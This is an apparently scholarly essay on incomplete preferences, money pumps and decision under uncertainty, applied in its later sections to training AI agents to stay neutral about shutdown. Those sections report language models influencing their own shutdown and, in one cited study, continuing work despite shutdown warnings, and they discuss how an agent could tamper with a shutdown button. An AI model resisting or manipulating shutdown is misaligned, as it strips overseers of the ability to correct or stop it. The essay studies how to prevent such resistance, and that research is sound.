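Some patterns are still informative. Suppose someone will pay for a higher salary in either career but never pays to move between the careers, whatever the salaries on each side. Indifference can't explain this. If they were indifferent between A and B, they would pay a little to swap B for A+. Wentworth accepted that choices usually leave preferences open, but pointed out that this particular pattern requires a gap. Thornley gives another example, an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses B+. The two trades suggest indifference, and an indifferent agent would accept B+. (A determined sceptic can reply that the agent wanted A all along and took a roundabout route.)

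DSM doesn't always produce the pattern that Wentworth described. In the single-sweetening case, the person must swap A for B whenever they can see that A+ will be available afterwards, and they might pay a small fee to do so. An observer who saw only that swap would conclude that the person prefers music to law. Petersen replied that the person is still free to end up with B or A+, so the rule hasn't favoured one career over the other. This is true of the final results, but another participant objected that in some applications we also care about the steps that lead to them.

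### Why it matters whether the gap lasts

Much of this debate is about the question Thornley asks in *The Shutdown Problem*, which is how to build artificial agents that shut down when somebody presses a button, don't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The proposed solution is to train agents to lack a preference between any two "trajectories" of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, which builds on the proposal, calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because slightly improving the longer trajectory would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and slightly improving the shorter one would give it a reason to seek shutdown. If the lack of preference survives such improvements, the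 agent can care about doing its job well without caring when it stops.

If the gap closed, the agent might start using resources to influence the button. It could also make a trade like the one between John and David, preventing shutdown in some situations and causing it in others so that the overall chance stayed the same. In the discussion of *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, a reader asked why that would be bad, and another replied that people want to decide for themselves when to press the button. Thornley answers the threat of trammelling with a further principle, that an agent should prefer one option to another if the first does at least as well for every shutdown time and better for at least one. Suppose leaving the button alone yields 1 unit of utility before an early shutdown and 3 before a late one, while blocking it uses up resources and yields 0 and 2. The agent then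 strictly prefers to leave the button alone, even if blocking it would make a late shutdown much more likely. Thornley expects this preference to survive because trammelling turns gaps into preferences but doesn't reverse preferences the agent already has. His answer is weak in assuming that resistance always requires giving something up, since a machine with idle time might be able to tamper with the button without any loss.

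### A complete agent that does just as well

One critic of these proposals grants that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be capable, but thinks this hardly matters. The critic argues that for any such agent, somebody could easily build a similarly powerful one with complete preferences, which would often be simpler and wouldn't need a special rule such as DSM. The first agent would accept either option wherever it has a gap, so completing its preferences only requires a way of breaking ties.

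The construction is indeed easy. For the person choosing between law and music, we could average the two utility functions and tell an agent to maximise the result. The average never ranks a dominated plan first, so the new agent avoids every loss that DSM avoids. It also doesn't have to remember what it turned down.

But the new agent behaves differently where the old one had a gap. With equal weights, A+ scores 8.5 and B scores 7.5, so an agent that holds B will pay to swap it for A+, which the person with the gap had no need to do. In the shutdown case, a tie-breaker of this kind would give the agent a reason to pay for an earlier or later shutdown, which the gap was meant to prevent. The critic doubted that the choice of tie-breaker would make much difference to an agent's behaviour, but in this case having one at all does.

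If the two agents are equally capable, then capability alone gives nobody a reason to prefer the one with complete preferences. But the objection does show that any agent with preference gaps has a similar counterpart with complete preferences that is at least as easy to build. A developer who wants the gaps therefore has to aim for them and check that they are still there after training.

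## What changes when outcomes are uncertain?

In most of the cases so far, Dina has known what each choice would lead to. Under uncertainty, she may have to compare gambles whose outcomes she can't rank, or she may have no definite probabilities for the outcomes. Either way, she can choose permissibly whatever she learns and still carry out a plan that she dispreferred at the start.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

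Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) describes a case that we can adapt to Dina's contracts. A recruiter tosses a fair coin where Dina can't see it to decide which of two boxes gets the law firm's contract (A) and which gets the orchestra's (B). He then adds $1 to the right-hand box while she watches.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | A + $1 | B + $1 |
| Left-hand box | B | A |

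This is called opaque sweetening, because Dina can see the dollar but not the contract it goes with. Each box gives her an even chance of either career, and only the right-hand box has the dollar. But however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the contents of the right-hand box to those of the left-hand one.

Hare argues both sides. The dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and Dina knows of no reason to take the other. If there were only one box and she could take it with or without the dollar, she would have to take the dollar, and her chances in that game are the same as in this one. On the other hand, if she could look inside both boxes, she would have no preference between them, and surely she may defer to her better-informed self.

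Hare offers two competing theories of what Dina may do here. Under deferentialism, she may take either box. Prospectism permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some way of filling in her missing preferences. On the utility function that leans toward law, where $1,000 is worth one point, the right-hand box has an expected utility of 7.501 and the left-hand box 7.5. The function that leans toward music gives the same values. Every other way of filling in her preferences also favours the right-hand box, so prospectism requires her to take it. Dubra and colleagues' approach, which uses sets of utility functions, gives the same result, as does DSM.

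Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, state the two principles in conflict:

- **Stochastic Dominance** requires Dina to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, it gives her at least as high a chance of something at least as preferred, and for some outcome a higher chance. Both boxes give her a 50% chance of something at least as preferred as A, and the same for B. Only the right-hand box gives her any chance of something at least as preferred as A + $1.
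- **Statewise Maximality** permits her not to prefer a gamble if, in every state of the world, she doesn't prefer its outcome to the other gamble's outcome. It therefore permits her to take either box.

### Is the dollar a good enough reason?

Bales and colleagues defend a principle close to Statewise Maximality, which they call Competitiveness. They answer Hare's argument from the dollar with a case in which a charity helps someone whose house has burnt down. A coin toss decides which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The charity adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each box. On heads, the left-hand box holds the casual voucher and a suit, which the person wants far more than any other combination on offer, so they should take the left-hand box. But if we list the goods separately, both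 boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand box has the dollar.

This shows that we can't always add up reasons item by item. But the suit matters so much because it goes well with the casual clothes, whereas Dina's dollar is worth the same to her in either career. Prospectism is also consistent with the example, because it compares whole outcomes.

Bales and colleagues also doubt the comparison with the one-box game, where Dina should take the dollar whatever the odds because she gets the same contract either way. Suppose that in the two-box game the recruiter rolls a die and puts A in the right-hand box only on a six. Prospectism then permits her to take either box, so it doesn't seem to capture why the dollar mattered in the one-box game. Hare could reply that the boxes now offer different chances of a legal career, so Dina is no longer choosing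 only whether to have a dollar.

Dina can't adopt every attitude that she expects her better-informed self to have. Francis and Gustafsson compare a gamble that pays A+ on heads and A on tails with one that pays A on heads and A+ on tails. Dina should be indifferent between them now, even though she knows that she won't be once she sees the coin. Defenders of Statewise Maximality therefore need to explain why a lack of preference should be treated differently from other attitudes.

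Miriam Schoenfield suggested an explanation in 2014. Decision theory should help us get outcomes we prefer, and the right-hand box can't get Dina anything she prefers to what is in the other. Francis and Gustafsson reply that if states with a gap count as neutral, we should also accept a stronger principle. It requires her to prefer a gamble that is better in some states and not dispreferred in any. Suppose three states are equally likely:

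| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket P | A+ | B | A |
| Ticket Q | A | A+ | B |
| Ticket R | B | A | A+ |

Dina prefers P's outcome to Q's in state 1 and has no preference between their outcomes in the other two states. Likewise, she prefers Q's outcome to R's in state 2, and R's to P's in state 3. Under the stronger principle, her preferences among the three tickets are therefore circular, even though the tickets offer the same chances.

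Francis and Gustafsson propose looking instead at what makes the outcomes attractive. A legal career pays better and a musical career is more fulfilling. Both boxes offer the same chances of each career, so neither fulfilment nor the difference in salaries favours either box overall, but the extra dollar favours the right-hand box.

They also argue for this directly, using transitivity and Savage's sure-thing principle, which lets Dina ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Let C be unemployment, which is worse than either contract in every respect she cares about. They assume that when one outcome is at least as good as another in every such respect, she doesn't mind which of two equally likely states brings which outcome. They then change a gamble in three steps.

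| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gamble | A | B | C |
| Swap A and C | C | B | A |
| Swap C and B | B | C | A |
| Swap C and A | B | A | C |

Each step swaps C with a contract, so Dina is indifferent to it. By transitivity, she is indifferent between the top and bottom rows. The rows are the same in state 3, so she is also indifferent between getting A in state 1 and B in state 2, and getting B in state 1 and A in state 2. So in the two-box game, she shouldn't mind swapping the contracts between the boxes. The left-hand box would then hold the contract now in the right-hand box, but without the dollar. She prefers the current right-hand box to that, so by transitivity she also prefers it to the current left-hand box.

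To resist the argument, a defender of Statewise Maximality has to give up transitivity, give up the sure-thing principle, or deny that equally likely states are interchangeable even when Dina can compare the outcomes.

Doody describes a difficult case for prospectism in *Hard Choices Made Harder*. Suppose the right-hand box contains $20 instead of $1. Dina can either pay $2.50 for the right-hand box or roll a die. If she rolls a one, she gets the left-hand box. Otherwise, she gets the right-hand box for free.

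| | Heads, die shows 1 | Heads, die shows 2–6 | Tails, die shows 1 | Tails, die shows 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

Rolling has a five-in-six chance of turning out better than paying, and it never gives her a result she likes less than what she would get by paying. But both options give her an even chance of each career. If she values money linearly and regardless of her career, $17.50 for certain is better than an average of about $16.67, so prospectism requires her to pay. Most of us would pay a little to avoid an unlikely loss, but Dina would not regard even the unlikely result as a loss.

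Doody thinks the most promising responses are either to accept that the agent must pay or to give up transitivity. Accepting that she must pay seems better. The requirement is odd, but it comes from treating equal chances equally, and giving up transitivity would cause her worse problems in a sequence of choices.

### Swapping gambles

Suppose Dina holds the right-hand box with $1 in it, and the recruiter offers to swap it for the left-hand box. Statewise Maximality permits the swap. He then offers her a third box, which holds the same contract as the right-hand box but no dollar. However the coin landed, she has no preference between the contracts in the left-hand and third boxes, so she may swap again. If she does, she ends up with the contract she started with and $1 less.

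This is the single-souring money pump with gambles in place of contracts, and the loss is certain. Stochastic Dominance forbids the first swap, and the Caprice Rule would forbid the second.

The stronger principle has a worse result, because if Dina holds ticket P and judges each swap alone, it requires her to swap P for R, R for Q and Q for P, even for a small fee each time. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible theory that respects a principle like Statewise Maximality will violate transitivity. He accepts that agents with preferential gaps can be money-pumped anyway, but considers the money pump against intransitive preferences a more serious threat.

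Stochastic Dominance doesn't protect Dina from every pump. Martin Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, shows that prospectism permits a series of choices that the agent knows will lead to a sure loss. (He is not the Petersen who devised DSM.) We should expect this, because prospectism permits both swaps in the original single-souring pump, the first on some completions and the second on others.

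Dina also faces a new problem if she can look before she decides. Suppose she opens the right-hand box and may then swap it for the other. If she finds A + $1, the other box must hold B, and she may swap because she has no preference between them. Likewise, if she finds B + $1, she may swap for A. But swapping whatever she finds amounts to choosing the left-hand box, even though she preferred the right-hand box before she looked.

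The stakes can be higher than a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson describe a job with a choice between two offers:

- The plain offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday.
- The mystery offer is an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days.

The mystery offer averages $150,000 and 30 days of holiday. Someone who values money and holidays linearly would presumably prefer the plain offer, even if they had no preference between it and either of the mystery packages. But if they could find out which package the mystery offer contained before deciding, maximality would permit them to take it in either case. If they did, they would end up with the gamble they dispreferred, which averages $10,000 and five days less than the plain offer.

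Someone might try to avoid this by denying that they should prefer the plain offer, and Negative Dominance implies this denial. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The principle is weaker than its statewise version, and it allows Dina to prefer the box with the dollar because A + $1 is better than A.

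Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, find Negative Dominance plausible but show that it causes problems when a choice affects several people. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if we slightly improve the artist's. A coin toss will decide what kind of life each of two people leads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | one artist, one banker | one banker, one artist (roles reversed) |
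| Lottery 2 | two artists with slightly improved lives | two bankers |

Each person has an even chance of either life in both lotteries, but in Lottery 2 the artist's life is better. So Lottery 2 seems better for everybody. But no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, since one artist and one banker is incomparable with two of either. Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability. They add that the most natural response for anyone who still believes in incomparability is to give up Negative Dominance. If so, people with gaps in their preferences may prefer the plain job offer, and have to be careful about what they do when they learn more.

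### A bet on a fair coin

Dina can have the same problem when only money is at stake and she can rank every outcome. Suppose a bet costs $0.40 and pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. Let U be a proposition she knows little about, such as "there is life on a certain distant planet". U is independent of the coin toss, and she can say only that its probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. Before she decides whether to bet, she will learn whether "heads if and only if U" is true.

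Suppose she prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in her range. Economists call such preferences Bewley preferences, after Truman Bewley. At the start, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $1 − $0.40 = $0.10 whatever the probability of U, so she would take it if she had to decide then.

Let p be the probability of U.

1. "Heads if and only if U" is true if the coin lands heads and U is true, or if it lands tails and U is false. The probability is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, so she expects either answer equally.
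2. If it is true, the probability of heads becomes 0.5p ÷ 0.5 = p.
3. If it is false, the coin landed heads only if U is false, so the probability of heads becomes 1 − p.

After either answer, the probability of heads could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, because Dina has learned whether a coin she knew was fair matches something about which she has almost no idea. The bet is then worth anything from −$0.30 to $0.50. Dina has a gap between taking and declining it, so she may decline. Philosophers call this widening of the probability range dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in 1993.

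Here is what her four plans are worth at the start.

| Plan | Expected value | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet after either answer | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Bet only if the answer is "true" | 0.5(p − 0.4) | −$0.15 | $0.25 |
| Bet only if the answer is "false" | 0.5(0.6 − p) | $0.25 | −$0.15 |
| Never bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Dina prefers always betting to never betting, because always betting is worth ten cents more under every probability in her range. All three plans other than never betting are permissible at the start. But if she would decline whether she hears "true" or "false", she will carry out the plan of never betting.

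She loses in expectation but not for certain, since declining saves her forty cents if the coin lands tails. Someone who sees her decline after "true" also can't tell from that choice alone what she is doing, because she might have accepted after "false", and betting only after "false" was a permissible plan. At the start, DSM rules out the plan of never betting, but to avoid carrying out that plan she has to settle what she would do after each answer.

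The loss is clearer when the bet is repeated. If she took a hundred such bets, each with a new coin, she would have about a 97% chance of finishing ahead, whereas she would gain nothing by declining them all.

A standard axiom of dynamic consistency doesn't rule out the problem. It requires Dina to prefer betting after an answer if and only if, at the start, she preferred a plan of betting after that answer alone to a plan of never betting. She satisfies it because she has no preference at the start or after the answer. Her ten cents depend on what she would do after both answers, but the axiom applies to one answer at a time. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proved that Bewley preferences satisfy the axiom if the agent updates every probability in its set by Bayes's rule.

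### Filling the gap with caution

Economists often complete Bewley preferences with a cautious rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set of probabilities. With this rule, Dina can rank any two options. At the start, she prefers betting, whose lowest value is $0.10. After either answer, the bet's lowest value is −$0.30, so she prefers to decline. Declining after either answer was optional before she adopted the rule, but now it is required.

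*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* illustrates the problem with a government that consults climate scientists. The climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide may be low, medium or high. The scientists agree that the probability of low is one third, but have no idea how the remaining two thirds divide between medium and high. Policy f works if sensitivity is low or high, and policy g works if it is medium or high. The cautious rule favours g, because g is known to have a two-thirds chance of working, whereas the chance for f may be only one third. If the government then learns that sensitivity isn't high, the lowest chance for f is still one third, but g may have no chance, so the rule favours f. If sensitivity is high, both policies work. The government may therefore regret choosing g but can never regret choosing f.

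Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved that the cautious rule is dynamically consistent if and only if the set of probabilities is rectangular. To test for this, take the probabilities of the possible answers from one member of the set. Then, for each answer, take the probabilities conditional on it from any member, possibly a different one each time. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution we can build this way.

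Dina's set isn't rectangular, because if the probability of heads is 0.1 after "true", it has to be 0.9 after "false". A rectangular set must also include a distribution on which the probability is 0.1 after either answer, and therefore 0.1 before she hears the answer. Adding all such combinations widens the initial probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9. The bet's lowest value at the start is then −$0.30, so the cautious rule requires her to decline it then.

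She is now consistent, but only because she treats a coin she knows is fair as if it might be heavily biased. She wouldn't have to if nobody were going to tell her about U. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* defends enlarging the set in this way, comparing it to adding experts to a panel on which each expert has a veto. A larger panel agrees less often, so the preferences that the cautious rule has to complete become even less complete. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci think consistency is compelling only when ambiguity can't affect the comparison. Dina's initial comparison, which involved a fair coin, seemed to be such a case until she expected to hear about U.

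### Pumping an agent with complete preferences

The cautious rule can also cost her money. Suppose Dina uses it with her original set of probabilities and has already taken the bet. Unless she pays him five cents to go away, a bookmaker will tell her whether "heads if and only if U" is true and then let her cancel the bet for a full refund.

She reasons backwards. Whatever he tells her, she will prefer to cancel, so refusing to pay will leave her with nothing. The bet is worth ten cents to her now, or five after paying him, so she pays. She could have kept the bet for free by refusing to pay and then refusing to cancel. Her preferences are complete and require every step, so this is a forcing money pump.

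Elga and Gustafsson show that this doesn't depend on the cautious rule. Their argument covers any agent that prefers betting on a clear proposition, such as heads, to betting on an ambiguous one, such as U, and prefers betting against heads to betting against U. They assume that the agent's preferences stay complete and transitive as it learns, and that it ignores states it has ruled out. The agent again learns whether "heads if and only if U" is true.

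1. If it is true, a bet on heads and a bet on U pay exactly the same, so the agent no longer prefers the bet on heads. Nor does it prefer the bet against heads to the bet against U.
2. If it is false, exactly one of heads and U is true. A bet against heads then pays the same as a bet on U, and a bet against U pays the same as a bet on heads.
3. So if the answer is "false", the agent can't still prefer heads to U and also prefer the bet against heads to the bet against U. That would mean preferring the bet on heads to the bet on U and the bet on U to the bet on heads.
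4. At least one of its two original preferences will therefore disappear whichever answer it hears.

A preference that is certain to disappear is enough for a pump like the bookmaker's. The preference may become a tie instead of reversing, so in the general version the agent starts with a slightly worse version of the bet, which it will then strictly prefer to give up. The agent accepts a further small penalty to avoid hearing the answer. As with the Precaution Money Pump, the argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake. The same argument works for agents that like ambiguity if the two propositions are swapped, and Elga and Gustafsson give another version for naive and myopic agents.

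This also explains how a rectangular set helped Dina. Once the probability of heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, she no longer prefers a bet on the coin to a bet on U, so the argument can't start. But a set that is rectangular for one question needn't be rectangular for another. If she still prefers some clear bet to an ambiguous one in the way Elga and Gustafsson describe, the argument can be made against her with a different question.

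Completeness is therefore not enough to protect an agent from a forcing money pump. Dina would avoid this one if she assigned U a single probability. If that probability were 0.7, for example, she would refuse to pay, then keep the bet if the answer was "true" and cancel it if the answer was "false". She would be glad to hear the answer, because that plan is worth fifteen cents.

Dina's original, incomplete preferences also let her avoid paying the bookmaker. If she pays, she is left with a bet worth five cents, whereas refusing and keeping the bet after either answer is worth ten cents on every probability in her range. Maximality applied to plans therefore rules out paying. She can keep the bet after either answer without acting against any preference, because she has a gap between keeping and cancelling. If she had completed her preferences with the cautious rule, she could follow the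 same plan only by resolute choice, keeping the bet when she preferred to cancel it.

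## Do AI systems show that capability brings complete preferences?

The claim that capable agents will have complete preferences is partly a prediction, so researchers can check it against real systems. Some have trained agents to have a preferential gap and measured whether the agents got worse at their tasks. Others have asked language models thousands of questions about their preferences to see whether more capable models give more orderly answers.

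### Rewarding a coin toss

Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown relies on a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST might prefer three coins to two if shutdown comes late in both cases, but have no preference between three coins with a late shutdown and two coins with an early one.

To train for this, researchers need to define a gap in terms of something they can observe. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

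The paper's experiments use gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one cell at a time and collects coins. On the main board, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin it can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent trained with an ordinary reward, equal to the value of the coin, learns to press the button nearly every time.

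The alternative is Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same board many times in a row, and on run i its reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so the best short run and the best long run earn the same before the discount. There are k available lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

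Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first run was short. A second short run multiplies the reward by 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, while a long run multiplies it by 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05. An agent that remembered its earlier runs would alternate. But the researchers prevent it from remembering them, so it has to use the same probabilities every time, and it does best by choosing each length half the time. If it always chose the same length, it would earn a fifth of the undiscounted reward in the 32nd run.

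The researchers proved that any policy that maximises this reward also gets the highest possible scores on two measures:

- **Neutrality** is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, which measures how evenly it chooses. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a nine-to-one split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.
- **Usefulness** is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.

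### What the trained agents did

On the main board, the DReST agents scored 0.99 on Neutrality and 0.90 on Usefulness, while agents given the ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94. Both groups learned at about the same speed. In a separate test, the researchers stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, so developers may need only a rough estimate of m.

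These agents learned a table of moves for a single board. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 boards, then tested them on 200 new ones.

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality, new boards | Usefulness, training boards | Usefulness, new boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
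| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The DReST agents were more useful on new boards than the ordinary agents, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training boards too closely. Tuning may also have helped, since the researchers tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST and only 18 for PPO with the ordinary reward.

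A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results from fine-tuning two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A typical prompt asks the model to write a policy memo that could score 7 or 6 in a short run and 10 or 8 in a long one. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 79%. After training, both models were within two percentage points of an even split, and they almost never picked the worse result for either length.

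The team then tested whether the models would give something up to influence when shutdown happened, which the training prompts had not covered. In one prompt, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence shutdown | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

Influencing shutdown raises the expected score but makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late. An agent with a preferential gap between early and late shutdown should therefore not try to change the chances of either. Thornley and his co-authors compare an agent that did try to someone who freely decides to settle a choice by tossing a coin, and then pays to bias the coin.

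Qwen's average probability of choosing to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 after, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Neither model fully meets the researchers' definition of preferring to leave the chance of shutdown alone, because neither always does so. But the models didn't learn to answer at random, which would have put both figures near 0.5. An earlier test on a smaller Llama model was less convincing, because training cut the rate at which it influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%, about what random answers would produce.

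The controls gave mixed results. When influencing shutdown would improve the score at both lengths, Qwen correctly favoured it. Llama became reluctant to do so even then, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid such options whatever the consequences.

### A gap or a tie?

An indifferent agent might also choose at random, so a high Neutrality score doesn't prove that an agent has a gap. Sweetening one option can help distinguish a gap from indifference. In Cullen and colleagues' first language-model experiment, the long run's coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the short run's, depending on the prompt. The trained model still chose between the lengths almost evenly, with an average Neutrality of 0.97. An agent that is indifferent between a short run worth 30 and a long run worth 31 should prefer a long run worth 55 to that short run, so the model's near-even choices suggest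 that it has a gap.

The results have another possible explanation, because the reward divides each coin by the most the agent could have collected. Suppose an agent cares only about its share of the available coins. The best short run and the best long run both give it the full share, so it is indifferent between them and may choose between them at random. It would also leave the mayor's speech alone, since influencing shutdown lowers its share at either length. This agent has complete preferences about shares, but appears to have a gap in its preferences when the results are described in coins and run lengths. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, although it may not matter for shutdown which is right.

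None of these experiments offered an agent a series of trades like the recruiter's. The language models made a single choice in each prompt. Gridworld runs do involve several moves, so an agent could make the single-souring mistake by heading for the button and then turning back too late to reach the best coin for a short run. This would lower its Usefulness score, but so would ordinary navigation errors, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. DReST also rewards the whole run, so it trains agents directly against this mistake. The results therefore show that agents can learn something like a gap and still do simple tasks well, but not whether such agents would avoid dominated plans when they face offers unlike those in training.

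### The coins left behind

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the Usefulness score leaves out what neutral agents give up. On the main board of the first experiments, an agent that always presses the button can collect coins worth 3, while a perfectly neutral agent collects 2.5 on average. Both can get a full Usefulness score because it compares each run only with others of the same length. If the coin in the long run were worth 1,000, a perfectly neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time, so there is no limit to how much it could lose.

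Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you will be richer if you haven't paid, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying affects whether you go to jail. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of run and ignores that it could choose a longer one.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because a score based on total coins would reward agents for preferring longer runs. But Thorstad is still right to call the loss a safety tax.

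An agent with a preferential gap between two coins early and three coins late has not ended up with anything it disprefers, so the argument from capability doesn't apply to it. But the person who wanted the coins has lost something. In practice, that loss may push developers towards complete preferences more strongly than any money pump would, since they judge agents by how much work they get done. The agents that Cullen and colleagues trained with the ordinary reward scored 0.00 on Neutrality when tested on new boards, without anybody trying to exploit them.

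Thorstad also questions whether the tax is worthwhile. Thornley's theorem about shutdown assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that respected people's wishes would care whether it had interfered, at least once somebody had asked it to shut down. It would also take the request as evidence that carrying on might be dangerous. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

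He also finds the experimental evidence of shutdown resistance thin. In the most comprehensive study he discusses, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models kept working on maths problems in 88% to 95% of trials despite a shutdown warning. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

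These are good reasons not to assume that every capable agent will resist being shut down, but they are weaker as objections to POST, which Thornley intends as a safeguard in case an agent does not care what people want. Thorstad replies that someone still has to show that agents would care so little about people that they would cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning.

### Asking language models what they prefer

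The best-known evidence that capability brings completeness comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and measured capability by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

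More capable models gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as emerging completeness. These models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The largest models produced cycles in under 1% of the sampled triples, compared with 25% expected from random answers, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. A single utility function also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately than those of smaller models.

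The low rate of cycles is good evidence that these models' answers follow an order. Their decisiveness is poor evidence that their preferences are complete, because the models couldn't answer that they had no preference. A person who can't rank law against music but always settles deadlocks in favour of law would seem decisive. Someone who was indifferent and tossed a coin would seem undecided, although indifference is compatible with completeness. The lack of cycles doesn't rule out gaps in the models' preferences either. A person with two utility functions who averaged them whenever they were forced to answer would never produce a cycle.

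Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a test closer to sweetening. They took 146 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven steps. After checking the order of the steps, they kept 100 ladders. They asked each model to choose between every step and 30 other outcomes, repeating each question twenty times. If a model's preferences are complete and transitive, it should choose the ladder's outcome at least as often after each improvement. Comparing each ladder with each of the 30 outcomes gave 3,000 sequences per model, and they counted how many of these never fell from one step to the next.

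| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |

When the models compared two steps on the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average. The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the middle one, so coherence did not simply increase with size. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

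A high score on this test can also be misleading, because a model passes if it picks the same side at every step. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but was among the models that responded least to improvements.

Ajayi and colleagues treat each dip as incoherence. That would be correct for an agent with complete preferences, but an agent with a gap in its preferences might show the same dips without being incoherent. The person with two careers may choose A over B one day and B over A+ the next without acting against any preference. With reasoning on, the models passed only 39% of the time on questions about personal freedom and 43% on religion, compared with 89% on life and species. If gaps come from conflicting values, we might expect them on questions about freedom and religion. The researchers suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in their training data.

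Sensitivity to wording could produce the same dips. The models usually gave the same answer each time they saw a particular pair, so they weren't simply choosing at random, but a small change in phrasing might have changed their answer. We can't tell from a forced choice whether a model has a gap in its preferences, is indifferent and breaks ties arbitrarily, or is responding to the phrasing.

Testing whether a model will give up points to avoid an option doesn't by itself show whether its preferences are complete. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses a game in which a model earns one, two or three points by choosing a number, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown or human oversight, whose length varies between prompts. A model that switches from 3 to 2 might be giving up a point to avoid shutdown, but it can answer only with a digit, so it can't report a gap in its preferences. The prompt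 also tells it to maximise points, so a model that keeps choosing 3 may just be following instructions.

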